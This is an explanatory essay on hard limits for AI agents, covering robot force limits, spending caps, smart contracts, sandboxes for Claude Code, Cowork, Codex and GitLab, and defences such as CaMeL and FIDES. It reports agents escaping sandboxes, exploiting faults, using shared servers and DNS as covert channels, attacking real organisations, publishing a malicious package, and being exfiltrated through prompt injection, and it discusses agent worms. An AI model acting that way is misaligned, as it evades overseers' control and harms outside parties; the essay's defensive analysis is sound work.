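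According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), designers can reduce a hazard by using a less dangerous material, keeping less of it, running the process under milder conditions or simplifying the plant. Guards leave the hazard in place. They include walls, sprinklers, operating rules and interlocks that cut a machine's power when somebody opens a gate. Ellis writes in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that this "bolt-on" protection "can and does fail".

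AIChE also acknowledges that the property that makes a material dangerous is often the one that makes it useful. Gasoline, for example, has to burn. Kletz accepted that some plants would always need large stocks of hazardous material, which good design and operation would have to keep under control.

### How hard a robot hits

Most industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences. In a *collaborative application*, a person and a robot share a space and may touch. The current international rules, ISO 10218 (2025), limit the force of that contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that these limits came unchanged from an earlier specification.

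DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists force limits by body region. A robot may press steadily with up to 140 newtons (N) on a hand or the chest, 160 N on a forearm and 65 N on the face. (The weight of one kilogram is about 10 N.) The limits double for a brief knock from which the person can recoil, except on the face and skull.

A robot's speed determines how hard it knocks somebody, because a mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy

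*K* = ½*mv*<sup>2</sup>.

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy. Zanella and colleagues show how to get from this energy to a force:

1. Take the arm's effective mass, *m*<sub>R</sub>, as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying.
2. If the struck body part has effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub> and can recoil, only part of the energy goes into squeezing it. That part is *E* = ½*v*<sup>2</sup> × *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). If the body part is trapped, all of the energy does, so *E* = ½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*<sup>2</sup>.
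3. Treat the flesh as a spring of stiffness *k*. The greatest force is then √(2*kE*).

Suppose a robot arm carrying nothing has 10 kg of moving parts, so its effective mass is 5 kg, and it hits a person's forearm. The specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, and DGUV's tests represent the forearm with a spring of stiffness 40 N per millimetre.

| Speed | Arm's kinetic energy | Peak force if the forearm can recoil | Peak force if it is trapped |
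|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.16 joules | 60 N | 112 N |
| 1 m/s | 2.5 joules | 239 N | 447 N |

The limit for a brief knock to the forearm is 320 N. At the higher speed, the robot arm stays within this limit if the person can recoil, but exceeds it if a table is behind the forearm.

The physics is more certain than how much force people can tolerate. DGUV took its force limits from a survey of 180 publications. A later report for DGUV noted that nobody had verified the specification's limits in experiments on people, and calculated replacements from tests on more than 100 volunteers.

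### Weak motors and restrained ones

A robot can stay below a force limit because its motors are too weak to exceed it, or because a controller restrains stronger motors. An agent that takes over the controller can remove that restraint. Only weak motors provide a hard limit, because no command can make a motor deliver more force than its windings, gears and power supply allow.

The 2025 rules recognise this difference. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a robot belongs to Class I only if it meets three conditions:

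- Its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less.
- It cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- It cannot exert more than 50 N.

The manufacturer must base these figures on the most the arm can do, "without being limited by robot or safety functions". A strong arm is therefore in Class II even if its program restricts it. In the study behind the rules, pain began above 50 newtons everywhere on the body. The standard allows less reliable safety controls on a Class I robot because it can do so little damage.

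Most robots that people call collaborative rely on software to keep their movements gentle. DGUV says that users can normally adjust the safety limits, except on miniature robots that are safe by design. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) find that the new vocabulary in the safety rules reflects a possible shift from physical stops to limits monitored by software. The 2025 edition of the rules also adds a section on cybersecurity, which requires manufacturers to assess whether an intruder could make the robot dangerous.

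The reliability figures for these controls are a poor guide to how well the controls would resist a hostile agent. One way to meet the Class II requirement is to keep dangerous failures of a safety function below about one per 2.3 million hours. That is an excellent rate for chance failures of parts, but a hostile agent might find a way to change the speed limit without any part failing.

### Losing only what was handed over

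A company can limit an agent's spending in a similar way. If it gives the agent a prepaid balance of $200 and no other access to company funds, the agent can waste or be cheated out of at most $200. The company cannot lose more, however clever the agent or a swindler is, provided that several conditions hold.

*The account must not offer credit.* Its balance must not go below zero or refill automatically. A $200 balance that refills every day could lose the company $73,000 a year. The card industry makes this condition easy to overlook. Ramp, which sells cards for agents, says such cards can draw on a bank account, a credit line or a prepaid balance. CoinGecko reports that Visa's and Mastercard's agent products are built around a card the customer already has, which may be a credit card. Apideck's *Agentic Payments Are Rewriting Spend Management From Scratch* reports that two lenders added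 "buy now, pay later" to one widely used type of agent payment in March 2026.

A hard limit can deny an agent the authority to accept terms on the company's behalf. Without that limit, the agent might pay a $150 deposit on a three-year lease and leave the company owing $20,000.

The agent's balance limits the company's losses only if the agent creates no liability to third parties. If the agent spends $30 on an advertisement that libels a competitor, the competitor may sue the company for far more than the balance.

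The issuer's ledger is also software, so an agent might break into it and spend more than $200. The extra money would be the issuer's, and the company would have to cover it only if it had agreed to do so or a court held it responsible. The limit on the company's loss therefore depends partly on law, which makes it less reliable than the physical limit of a weak motor. It also protects only the company.

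A card with a spending limit may draw on an account that holds much more than the limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers single-use cards, caps on the amount and frequency of spending, and restrictions on the type of shop. A customer can also use its own software to approve or decline each payment, but this check fails if the agent can alter the software or get a payment approved with a misleading description.

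| Arrangement | Intended limit | Possible loss if the spending rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance of $200, no refills | $200 | $200 |
| Card capped at $200, drawing on a $10,000 credit line | $200 | $10,000 |
| Program that holds $50,000 and pays out $200 a day | $200 a day | $50,000 |

An agent can still make a bad purchase with a card limited to a single transaction. The limit prevents a second purchase, but Ramp is wrong to claim that it "eliminates any risk of error or overspending".

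### Limits written into smart contracts

The program in the table's last row could be a *smart contract*, which runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract holds money and pays it out according to its code, so no bank employee can waive its daily limit. But anyone can send it requests, and if the code has a fault, a thief may be able to empty the contract before anybody can respond.

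AI agents can already exploit many such faults. For *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real attacks on smart contracts and tested agents on isolated copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time of each attack. The best agents identified the fault in 37.5% of cases, exploited it in 43.7% and repaired it in 23.4%. The leading agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

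All of these contracts had a fault that a human thief had already exploited, and the models' training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts. The results therefore show that attacks are cheap, but not how often an agent could rob a carefully written new contract. An earlier test, EVMBench, used 120 faults from 40 code repositories. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMBench's developers concluded that agents had more trouble finding faults than repairing or exploiting them. If so, a contract's limit will get weaker as agents get better at searching code.

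A contract that only enforces a daily limit can be much shorter than one that runs a lending business, and someone might even prove that it works as intended. A simpler protection is to keep less money in the contract. A contract that holds $200 cannot lose $50,000 through any fault, unless the owner has also let it draw on other accounts.

### Small means and large harms

A limit on force or money prevents only harms that need a lot of force or money. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who asked whether a "wimpy" robot would be acceptable if it were handling a knife. Because pressure is force divided by area, a blade pressed with 50 N against a hundredth of a square centimetre of skin produces 5,000 N per square centimetre, about 25 times the limit for the back of a hand.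 The same arm could open a valve or press the button that starts a much stronger machine. For this reason, under ISO (2025), only a whole application can qualify as collaborative, never a robot alone.

A small purchase can also do harm out of proportion to its price. An agent might spend $20 to rent a server, copy its own code there and continue working outside the company's sandbox. It might pay a stranger to deliver a package without saying what is inside. A company can restrict the agent's card to approved sellers, but then it relies on a list that may contain a mistake.

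Small amounts also add up. Ten thousand agents with $200 each control $2 million, so the company has to cap the total as well as each balance. A thousand Class I arms pushing together could exert 50,000 N, enough to lift about five tonnes. A single arm pushing with 50 N at 250 millimetres per second delivers 12.5 watts, or about a million joules in a day, which would raise a one-tonne weight by 110 metres with a suitable jack and no friction. The force limit does not rule out such schemes, although they need equipment and time, and people would probably notice them.

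### How much work fits

Fifty newtons can hold up about 5 kg, including the gripper. A Class I arm also needs at least four seconds to move something one metre. It could sort small parts or handle test tubes, but it couldn't lift a car door or a full crate. The manufacturer normally has to count a moving base as part of the robot's mass, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II. Even under the looser contact limits, DGUV considers heavy workpieces unsuitable for workspaces that robots share with people.

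IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, says Class I is meant for "very weak robots" and predicts that the "vast majority" will be in Class II. If that means at least nine in ten, a hard limit on force covers at most a tenth of industrial robots. Those robots probably produce an even smaller share of the total value, because they can't weld or lift heavy loads.

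How useful a spending limit is depends on the size of the payments. A prepaid balance suits an agent that orders office supplies. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* also lists supplier payments and logistics among the uses of agents' cards. An agent that pays a $40,000 invoice must control at least $40,000 at that moment. A manager could release the money one invoice at a time, but that brings back the human approval that companies are trying to avoid.

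Most current agent work involves neither spending money nor moving machines. Judging by Anthropic's tool calls and Stein's downloads, software and other computing make up between nearly half and 90% of it. Even if all the rest consisted of spending money and moving machines, limits of this kind could apply to only between a tenth and about half of agents' work. The true share is probably a few per cent, since much of the rest is office work. There, an agent can do serious harm without spending anything, for example by sending the wrong document to the wrong person.

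## Coding, office and research agents in software sandboxes

Owners of agents that edit files, run programs and read documents rely on sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters, since limits on money and force do little to contain such agents. Sometimes a person or another AI model also approves individual actions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described these arrangements in detail, including how they make the agents less useful.

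### Three ways to contain Claude

Anthropic contains Claude differently in each of its three main agent products, but in all three it tries to limit the damage Claude could do. That potential damage keeps growing as people trust Claude with more. By May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have refused to allow in 2025.

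On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a *container*, a walled-off part of one of Anthropic's servers whose files last only for the session. An agent that broke out of the container would reach Anthropic's servers, which many customers share, but not the user's files, which stay on the user's computer. Most of Anthropic's preparation before launch went into protecting those servers. This arrangement is the safest for the user's computer, but Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on files stored on that computer.

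Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer because a coding agent can do little without the programmer's files, command line and network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, so the check rarely stopped anything, and they became less attentive as they saw more requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show that users let harmful actions through.

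Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude can read files and write inside the folder it is working on, but by default it has no network access. Because it can act within those limits without asking, permission requests fell by 84%.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt Claude more often. They watch for the work to go wrong instead of checking each step. This takes skill and attention, and it gets harder as commands grow more complicated and one person supervises several agents.

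Anthropic has since added a feature called auto mode, in which another AI model decides many approvals. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later built an attack that he says gets past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison reports that in a few of the runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

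Few office workers can judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for Claude Cowork that did not depend on users approving commands. It put the agent in a virtual machine with its own operating system, where the agent can see little of the user's computer beyond a folder the user has chosen. The user can allow Claude to read the folder only, to write to it, or to write to it but not delete files. Six mechanisms isolate the virtual machine. Two of them run outside it, so they would still work if Claude took complete control of the virtual machine.

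The first version of Cowork was too isolated to be practical. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not show the user what had gone wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, so that only the code run by the agent stayed inside. Anthropic thinks this reduced security only slightly. It also moved out the connections to local tools, some of which have to work with other programs on the user's computer. These tools now run with the same trust as any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer contains them.

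Isolation also makes Claude harder for companies to supervise, because the security software that normally monitors every program on an employee's computer doesn't work inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch what Claude is doing live.

Anthropic describes these boundaries as hard, in contrast to training, which only makes a model less likely to behave badly. A sandbox is more predictable than training because it handles the same request the same way every time. But its boundary depends on how the sandbox is implemented, so it is not a hard limit like the one in the example of the two lamps.

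### What an approved address allows

Cowork sends its traffic through a filter that allows connections only to listed addresses. The list has to include the address of Anthropic's service, because Cowork cannot work without the model. Somebody outside Anthropic showed how an attacker could abuse this access.

A malicious file in the user's folder contained a *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox "worked perfectly", as Anthropic puts it, but the filter still let the files out because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

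An administrator usually adds an address to an allowlist for one purpose, such as letting Claude consult the model. But a filter that checks only the address allows every request sent there, whatever the request does and whichever account it uses. If a list names 20 services and each offers 50 functions, the agent can use 1,000 functions, though the administrator may have been thinking of only 20. Anthropic therefore now treats each entry as granting capabilities rather than just naming a destination.

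The fix was a second filter, inside the virtual machine, that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued for that session. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The filter restricts the agent to the session's account when it uses the service, but still doesn't limit what it can do within that account.

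A similar problem affected ChatGPT, which can show small interactive programs in a sandboxed part of a web page. OpenAI let the surrounding page load scripts from only a few sites, including YouTube, but an attacker could get a YouTube function to return a script of the attacker's choosing. Researchers at Parameter Labs combined this with a separate bug that let the sandboxed part insert material into the page around it. An attacker could have used the two flaws together to expose the private data of anyone who opened a shared link. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid $5,000, which Willison thought was rather low.

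An agent with no harmful goal can also use an approved service to get around a limit. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test some virtual-machine software from a cloud environment that could not run it. Claude had GitHub run the tests on GitHub's computers and collected the results. Willison was pleased, but the code had run outside the environment meant to contain it, through a service the agent needed for ordinary work.

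### The defaults in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs commands on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains Codex's default limits and the reasons for them.

| Default | Work it preserves or blocks | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Codex can read almost any file that the user can | Preserves building and running programs, which need libraries stored all over the computer | Codex can read files that contain keys |
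| Codex can write only in its workspace, and not to certain settings there | Preserves editing code without a request for every change, but blocks changes elsewhere | Codex can tamper with software in the workspace that the user runs later |
| Codex has no network access | Blocks uploads, but also blocks downloading the libraries that a program needs | Other programs on the computer can still use the network |

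OpenAI gives an example of the harm in the middle row. A workspace often contains small helper programs, such as one that tidies code whenever the user saves a file. Codex could put malicious code into one of these helpers, and the user's editor would then run it outside the sandbox. The user might not notice, because the tools that list recent changes often ignore the folder where they are stored. OpenAI relies on the model's training to prevent this.

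The defaults also depend on one another. Letting Codex read nearly everything is fairly safe while it has no network access, because it can't send what it reads directly to an outside service. If the user allows downloads, Codex may be able to send out a secret key it has read. OpenAI lets users make specific files unreadable, which removes much of this risk if they remember to include every sensitive file.

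In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen explains why OpenAI's engineers rejected two stronger forms of isolation that Microsoft already provided. AppContainer gives a program only the access that its makers list beforehand. That suits a program with a fixed purpose, but Codex runs whatever tools it decides it needs. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, which would have cut Codex off from the user's real files and tools. It is also missing from some editions of Windows.

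This supports step 2 of the argument, that paid work needs wide access, better than counts of the tools customers install. Engineers who wanted a strong boundary rejected both of the ones available, mainly because the agent could not have done its job inside them. Convenience also played a part, since somebody could in principle rebuild a programmer's working environment inside a virtual machine. OpenAI says this can take a lot of work, and that some tasks depend on tools that run only on the user's own computer.

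OpenAI's first attempt at its own Windows sandbox blocked network access by changing settings that most programs check before they connect. This stopped ordinary tools from connecting, but any program could ignore the settings and connect directly. Wiesen calls the block "advisory", and some harmless programs would have bypassed it by accident. The present design runs the agent's commands under a separate user account, which the Windows firewall cuts off from the network. It needs an administrator's permission to set up and is much more complex than the first design, with several programs working together.

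OpenAI (2026) reports that, within the company, Codex can contact expected addresses without asking, cannot contact some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, so it can't use a search to pass a message to a site's owner. A second AI model approves requests that look low-risk. When a security alert concerns Codex, another agent reads the logs of what the user asked and what Codex did, and reports to the security staff.

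OpenAI's published example settings automatically allow every address under openai.com, which is convenient for a company whose staff use its own services all day. After the Cowork case, though, an administrator who copied that rule would have to ask what all those services can do, and for whose accounts. OpenAI restricts Codex logins to its own corporate workspace, which answers part of that question.

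### Jobs that run without a sandbox

An agent may still run if its sandbox fails to start. GitLab, a platform companies use to store and test software, offers agents that run inside a sandbox built by Anthropic. The sandbox needs certain software on the machine and permission to create isolated areas. If either is missing, the agent runs without the sandbox, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. The customer's list of approved network addresses then has no effect, although the job may finish normally.

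By default, GitLab runs a job even if its sandbox cannot start. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. Even then, GitLab cannot guarantee isolation for customers who supply their own software for the machine, because it only checks for a program with the right name. GitLab also says that a job's setup script runs before the sandbox starts and can read the access tokens of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit that script can therefore run code outside the sandbox with a colleague's access.

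GitLab recommends testing a sandbox by running a job inside it that tries to cross the boundary and prints what happened. This is a better test than reading the settings, which look the same whether or not anything enforces them.

### Agents that got out during training and testing

The largest known failure of 2026 happened in the systems OpenAI uses to train and test models. The agents there were allowed to reach the outside network only through a server that fetches software libraries for them. Such a server lets agents download what their programs need, which they cannot do under Codex's strictest default because it gives them no network access.

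The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, sets out what happened:

- Around April, agents began looking for a way onto the open internet.
- By late May, they had found one, through several previously unknown faults in the server. They also used the server as a shared message board and divided up the work. A team at OpenAI saw an agent posting there but took no action.
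- On 4 and 5 July, the agents sent so much traffic that the server crashed, and OpenAI responded. It rebuilt the server but did not fix a fault in the operating system that had been public for weeks.
- By 19 July, agents had administrator's rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters and were reading passwords for its cloud services.

The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking a cybersecurity test and had worked out that its answers might be stored there. OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safeguards for the test, as Willison notes, so containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox. The response came more than a month after the first sighting of the message board, and it did not stop the agents.

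The agents also ran code on machines belonging to Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes. One of Modal's customers had left an access point that anyone on the internet could use without a login. Modal's chief technology officer said that the company's own isolation had held. If so, the sandbox itself worked, and the agents could use it because the customer had not required a login.

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, across three incidents going back to April. Claude's prompt described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and got in through basic weaknesses, such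 as poor passwords. It attacked one company because the company's name matched that of a fictional one in the test.

In the most serious incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. To open an account there, it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. Its lack of money had blocked one route but did not prevent the harm. Automated scanners got the package removed after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

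These runs went unnoticed for up to three months. There were only six among 141,006, so someone checking 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. A job that tried to open an outside web page before the tests began would have revealed the mistake at once.

In late September, OpenAI caught another agent exchanging messages with an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and paused further training runs of its latest model. Because DNS lookups are meant for finding sites, using them to carry messages makes them a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

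The agents in these cases were mostly pursuing their assigned task. Anthropic says its models have also escaped a sandbox "helpfully", to finish a job, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

### Bugs, misconfigurations and wrong rules

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, separates the incidents in which agents exploited faults from those in which people had left a route open by mistake. The Cowork case fits neither description, because the software worked and the settings were what Anthropic intended. The failures therefore fall into three kinds:

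- *Bug*: the software that enforces a limit does not do what its makers intended.
- *Misconfiguration*: the software works, but somebody has set it up wrongly or failed to switch it on.
- *Wrong rule*: the software enforces exactly what the owner intended, and what the owner intended allows the harm.

One way to tell a misconfiguration from a wrong rule is to ask whether the owner would have seen a mistake if shown the actual set-up a day before the incident. Anthropic would have recognised internet access in a sealed test as a misconfiguration, but it would have approved Cowork's allowlist, which makes the allowlist a wrong rule.

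Claude Code had a bug of this sort. It read a folder's settings, and could run code in them, before the user had answered whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic received three reports of such bugs between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user agrees. An agent from the data company Snowflake could run listed commands without approval, but its check did not detect harmful commands inside listed ones. Willison distrusts all such lists and prefers sandboxing every command as if it might do anything.

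A gym's booking agent was limited by the wrong rule. According to CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, the agent's permissions determined which functions of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a user, an action, a particular record and a condition. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never have more authority than the first.

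| Case | What people relied on | What went wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's trust question | The user's consent | The program acted before the user answered | Bug |
| Snowflake's agent | A list of safe commands | The check missed a harmful command inside a safe one | Bug |
| OpenAI's training and tests | One server as the only way out | The server had unknown faults | Bug |
| Anthropic's tests | No internet access | The access existed | Misconfiguration |
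| Modal's customer | A private access point | It required no login | Misconfiguration |
| GitLab's agents | A sandbox around each job | The job could run without one | Misconfiguration |
| Claude Cowork | A list of approved addresses | An approved service accepted uploads to anyone's account | Wrong rule |
| The gym's agent | A list of permitted functions | Nothing tied a function to the right person | Wrong rule |

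Some cases belong to more than one kind. The attack on ChatGPT needed both a bug and a list of allowed sites that was too broad. OpenAI's agents first exploited unknown faults, but after 5 July the company was also running software with a fault it could have fixed.

In the internal test, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials 24 times out of 25. The failure came from a wrong rule, because the data left by a permitted path. Blocking the outside address would have stopped it.

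Engineers can reduce the number of bugs without making an agent less useful. Anthropic found that the widely used parts of its sandboxes held, while the parts it had written itself failed, so it advises others to be wary of custom components. But Claude Code and Codex both depend on Seatbelt, the sandboxing facility built into macOS, so a serious fault in Seatbelt could expose both at once. OpenAI's faulty server was also a widely used commercial product, so avoiding custom software would not have protected the company. Mathematical proof is another option for some of the code that enforces the limits.

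A test inside the sandbox can detect many misconfigurations in minutes. Wrong rules are harder to find because they produce no errors, and harder to remove because the work often requires the same permission that allows the harm. For example, Cowork has to contact Anthropic, and a booking agent has to change bookings. Better engineering can therefore make a sandbox enforce its owner's rules exactly without protecting the owner from harm the agent can do within those rules.

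### More precise rules

One way to fix a wrong rule is to make it more precise. Strands Box, a free sandbox that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, released in October 2026, takes this approach. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how the sandbox sends an agent's commands, code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. All four write to one shared record, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. An owner could forbid the agent to send anything to the internet after it has read a file of customer data, or let it publish code only after the tests have passed. Another rule might cap its payments at $100 a day.

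Such rules would have helped in several of the cases above, but they can also block legitimate work. An agent that answers complaints has to read the customer's file and then send a reply, so the rule about customer data would stop it from doing its job. The owner would need a rule that allows proper replies but blocks leaks, and the difference depends on what the text means.

The checkpoints also do not cover anything that bypasses them. If the owner gives the agent direct access to a folder, which is the simpler choice, the shared record does not include what the agent reads there, so the rule about customer data would never take effect for those files.

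Strands Box also has to interpret the agent's commands and code to judge them, which takes complicated software. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, acknowledges that its security depends on more code than a simpler sandbox's does, and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". Brooker also admits that the rules can look hard to read and write. He suggests having a coding agent write them, but someone still has to understand them well enough to notice a mistake.

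### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that the escape was unremarkable. He believed that an openly available model from 2025, with standard tools for testing network security, could have done the same in most networks. He said it was surprising only "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes" (quoted by Willison).

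Much of what emerged later supports him. OpenAI's staff saw the message board and did nothing, and the company left a known fault unfixed after the first alarm. Anthropic's agents already had internet access, so they did not have to escape. A careful company could have avoided all of this with ordinary precautions, without new research.

The faults in OpenAI's server are harder to blame on carelessness, because nobody knew about them and so nobody could have patched them. OpenAI could still have planned for the server to fail by putting a second barrier behind it and watching the traffic more closely. But some evidence suggests that the usual barriers are weak too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who let a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber try to break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough that the tester judged an off-the-shelf virtual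 machine insufficient for an agent with such skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display gave the model more to attack.

This can be reconciled with Anthropic's experience that standard components hold, because Anthropic was describing products in normal use, where few agents try to break the virtual machine. The tester gave that task to a model built for cybersecurity. A stripped-down virtual machine, with no display and few other features, would probably have been harder to break than the standard one.

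Ptacek's argument is also only partly reassuring. If he is right, most companies' networks are no harder to break out of than OpenAI's was, and many of those companies now run agents. Nobody has shown, however, that a 2025 model could have escaped from OpenAI's systems. Ptacek's view is compatible with the conclusion that containing useful agents depends on the quality of the engineering, which he says has been poor.

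Green worries instead about messages that spread from one agent to another. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they left one another instructions on their shared server, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green points out that agents belonging to different people could pass on instructions in the same way through email, Slack messages and shared documents. A message that takes over one agent and persuades it to send the message on would be a *worm*, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. He reports that a team at OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such messages, although nobody has yet seen a worm of this kind in the wild.

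After Anthropic's staff posted the malicious prompt from the credentials test in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string of characters to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Anthropic also expects problems with agents that have lasting memory, because an agent that has stored a malicious instruction will reload it every time it starts.

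Stronger sandboxes around each agent do not stop a worm that spreads through messages, because the messages travel by routes that the owners want to keep open. A rough calculation shows that making agents less likely to obey the messages would help. Suppose each agent that falls for the message sends it to 50 others. The worm spreads if, on average, more than one of them obeys. On a standard test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. At 0.1%, the 50 messages would compromise an average of 0.05 new agents and the worm would die out, while at 5% they would compromise 2.5 and it would grow.

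Whether an agent obeys a worm's message depends mostly on the agent's training, which a sandbox can't change, but a sandbox can limit how many messages the agent sends. If each agent could write to only ten others, the worm's message would have to succeed more than 10% of the time to keep spreading. AWS's example of such a limit allows an agent three Slack posts every ten minutes, or up to 432 a day. A limit of ten a day would do far more to stop a worm, but an agent that handles a company's correspondence could not work under it.

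## Agents held by rules that have been proved

The main reply to the argument is that software need not contain exploitable faults. If somebody proves that the program enforcing a limit has none, greater intelligence doesn't help an agent get past the limit, which then counts as hard as long as the premises of the proof hold. Such a limit can also restrict more than information. A programmer might prove that an agent pays only suppliers on a list, which no cap on bits could ensure.

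### An email assistant that plans before it reads

An assistant that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection because the model receives its owner's request and a stranger's message as one stream of text. Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL.

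Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Alice a summary of the week's emails about the budget. One of them comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward Dana's whole mailbox to an outside address. CaMeL first gives Dana's request to a planning model, along with a description of the tools but none of the emails. The planning model writes a short program:

```
emails  = search_emails("budget", days=7)
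summary = ask_reader("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(alice, summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, then runs the program.

1. It fetches the emails and labels each one with its source and the people who may read it.
2. It passes the emails to a second model, which has no tools and can only write the summary. The summary inherits the labels of every email that went into it.
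3. Before it sends the summary, it checks the labels against a policy.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model. That model may obey it, but it can only write text, and the planning model has already fixed the recipient of the program's only message. A more persuasive email wouldn't change the recipient. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the program lacks.

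*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Its policy for confidential material allows a text made from several sources to go only to people who could read all of them. If one budget email went to Dana, Alice and Bob, and another only to Dana and Bob, a system with this policy would refuse to send Alice a summary of both.

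These checks don't ensure that the summary is true. The stranger's email might cause the second model to leave out the other emails or invent a budget cut, and the checks would still allow the false summary to be sent to Alice.

### Work the rules prevent

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary jobs in four simulated settings and hides hostile instructions in what the agents read. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is small overall but varies with the job and the policy. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking jobs.

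Costa and colleagues report figures for each setting, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their checks stop most consequential actions that the agent chooses after reading untrusted text.

| Jobs completed, with no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

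Across the four settings, the unprotected agent averages 84% and FIDES averages 50%. In return, the checks stopped every attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. But Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An administrator wouldn't know in advance where attacks would come from. If they wrongly marked some data as trusted, an attacker could use it without finding a fault in the software.

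No model could finish some of the lost jobs under these rules. Forwarding three emails takes the same steps whatever they contain, but an agent has to read a file to follow the instructions in it. Once it has read the file, FIDES blocks it from scheduling a payment. Jobs whose steps depend on what the agent reads make up 5% of the office jobs in AgentDojo but over 40% of those in banking and on Slack.

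In such a job, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, which the rules exist to prevent. The user could mark the file as trusted, but then anyone who can edit it could direct the payments.

Better models recover much of the other lost work. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel jobs instead of 41%, because o1 was better at handling data it couldn't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that more capable models lost less to the restrictions.

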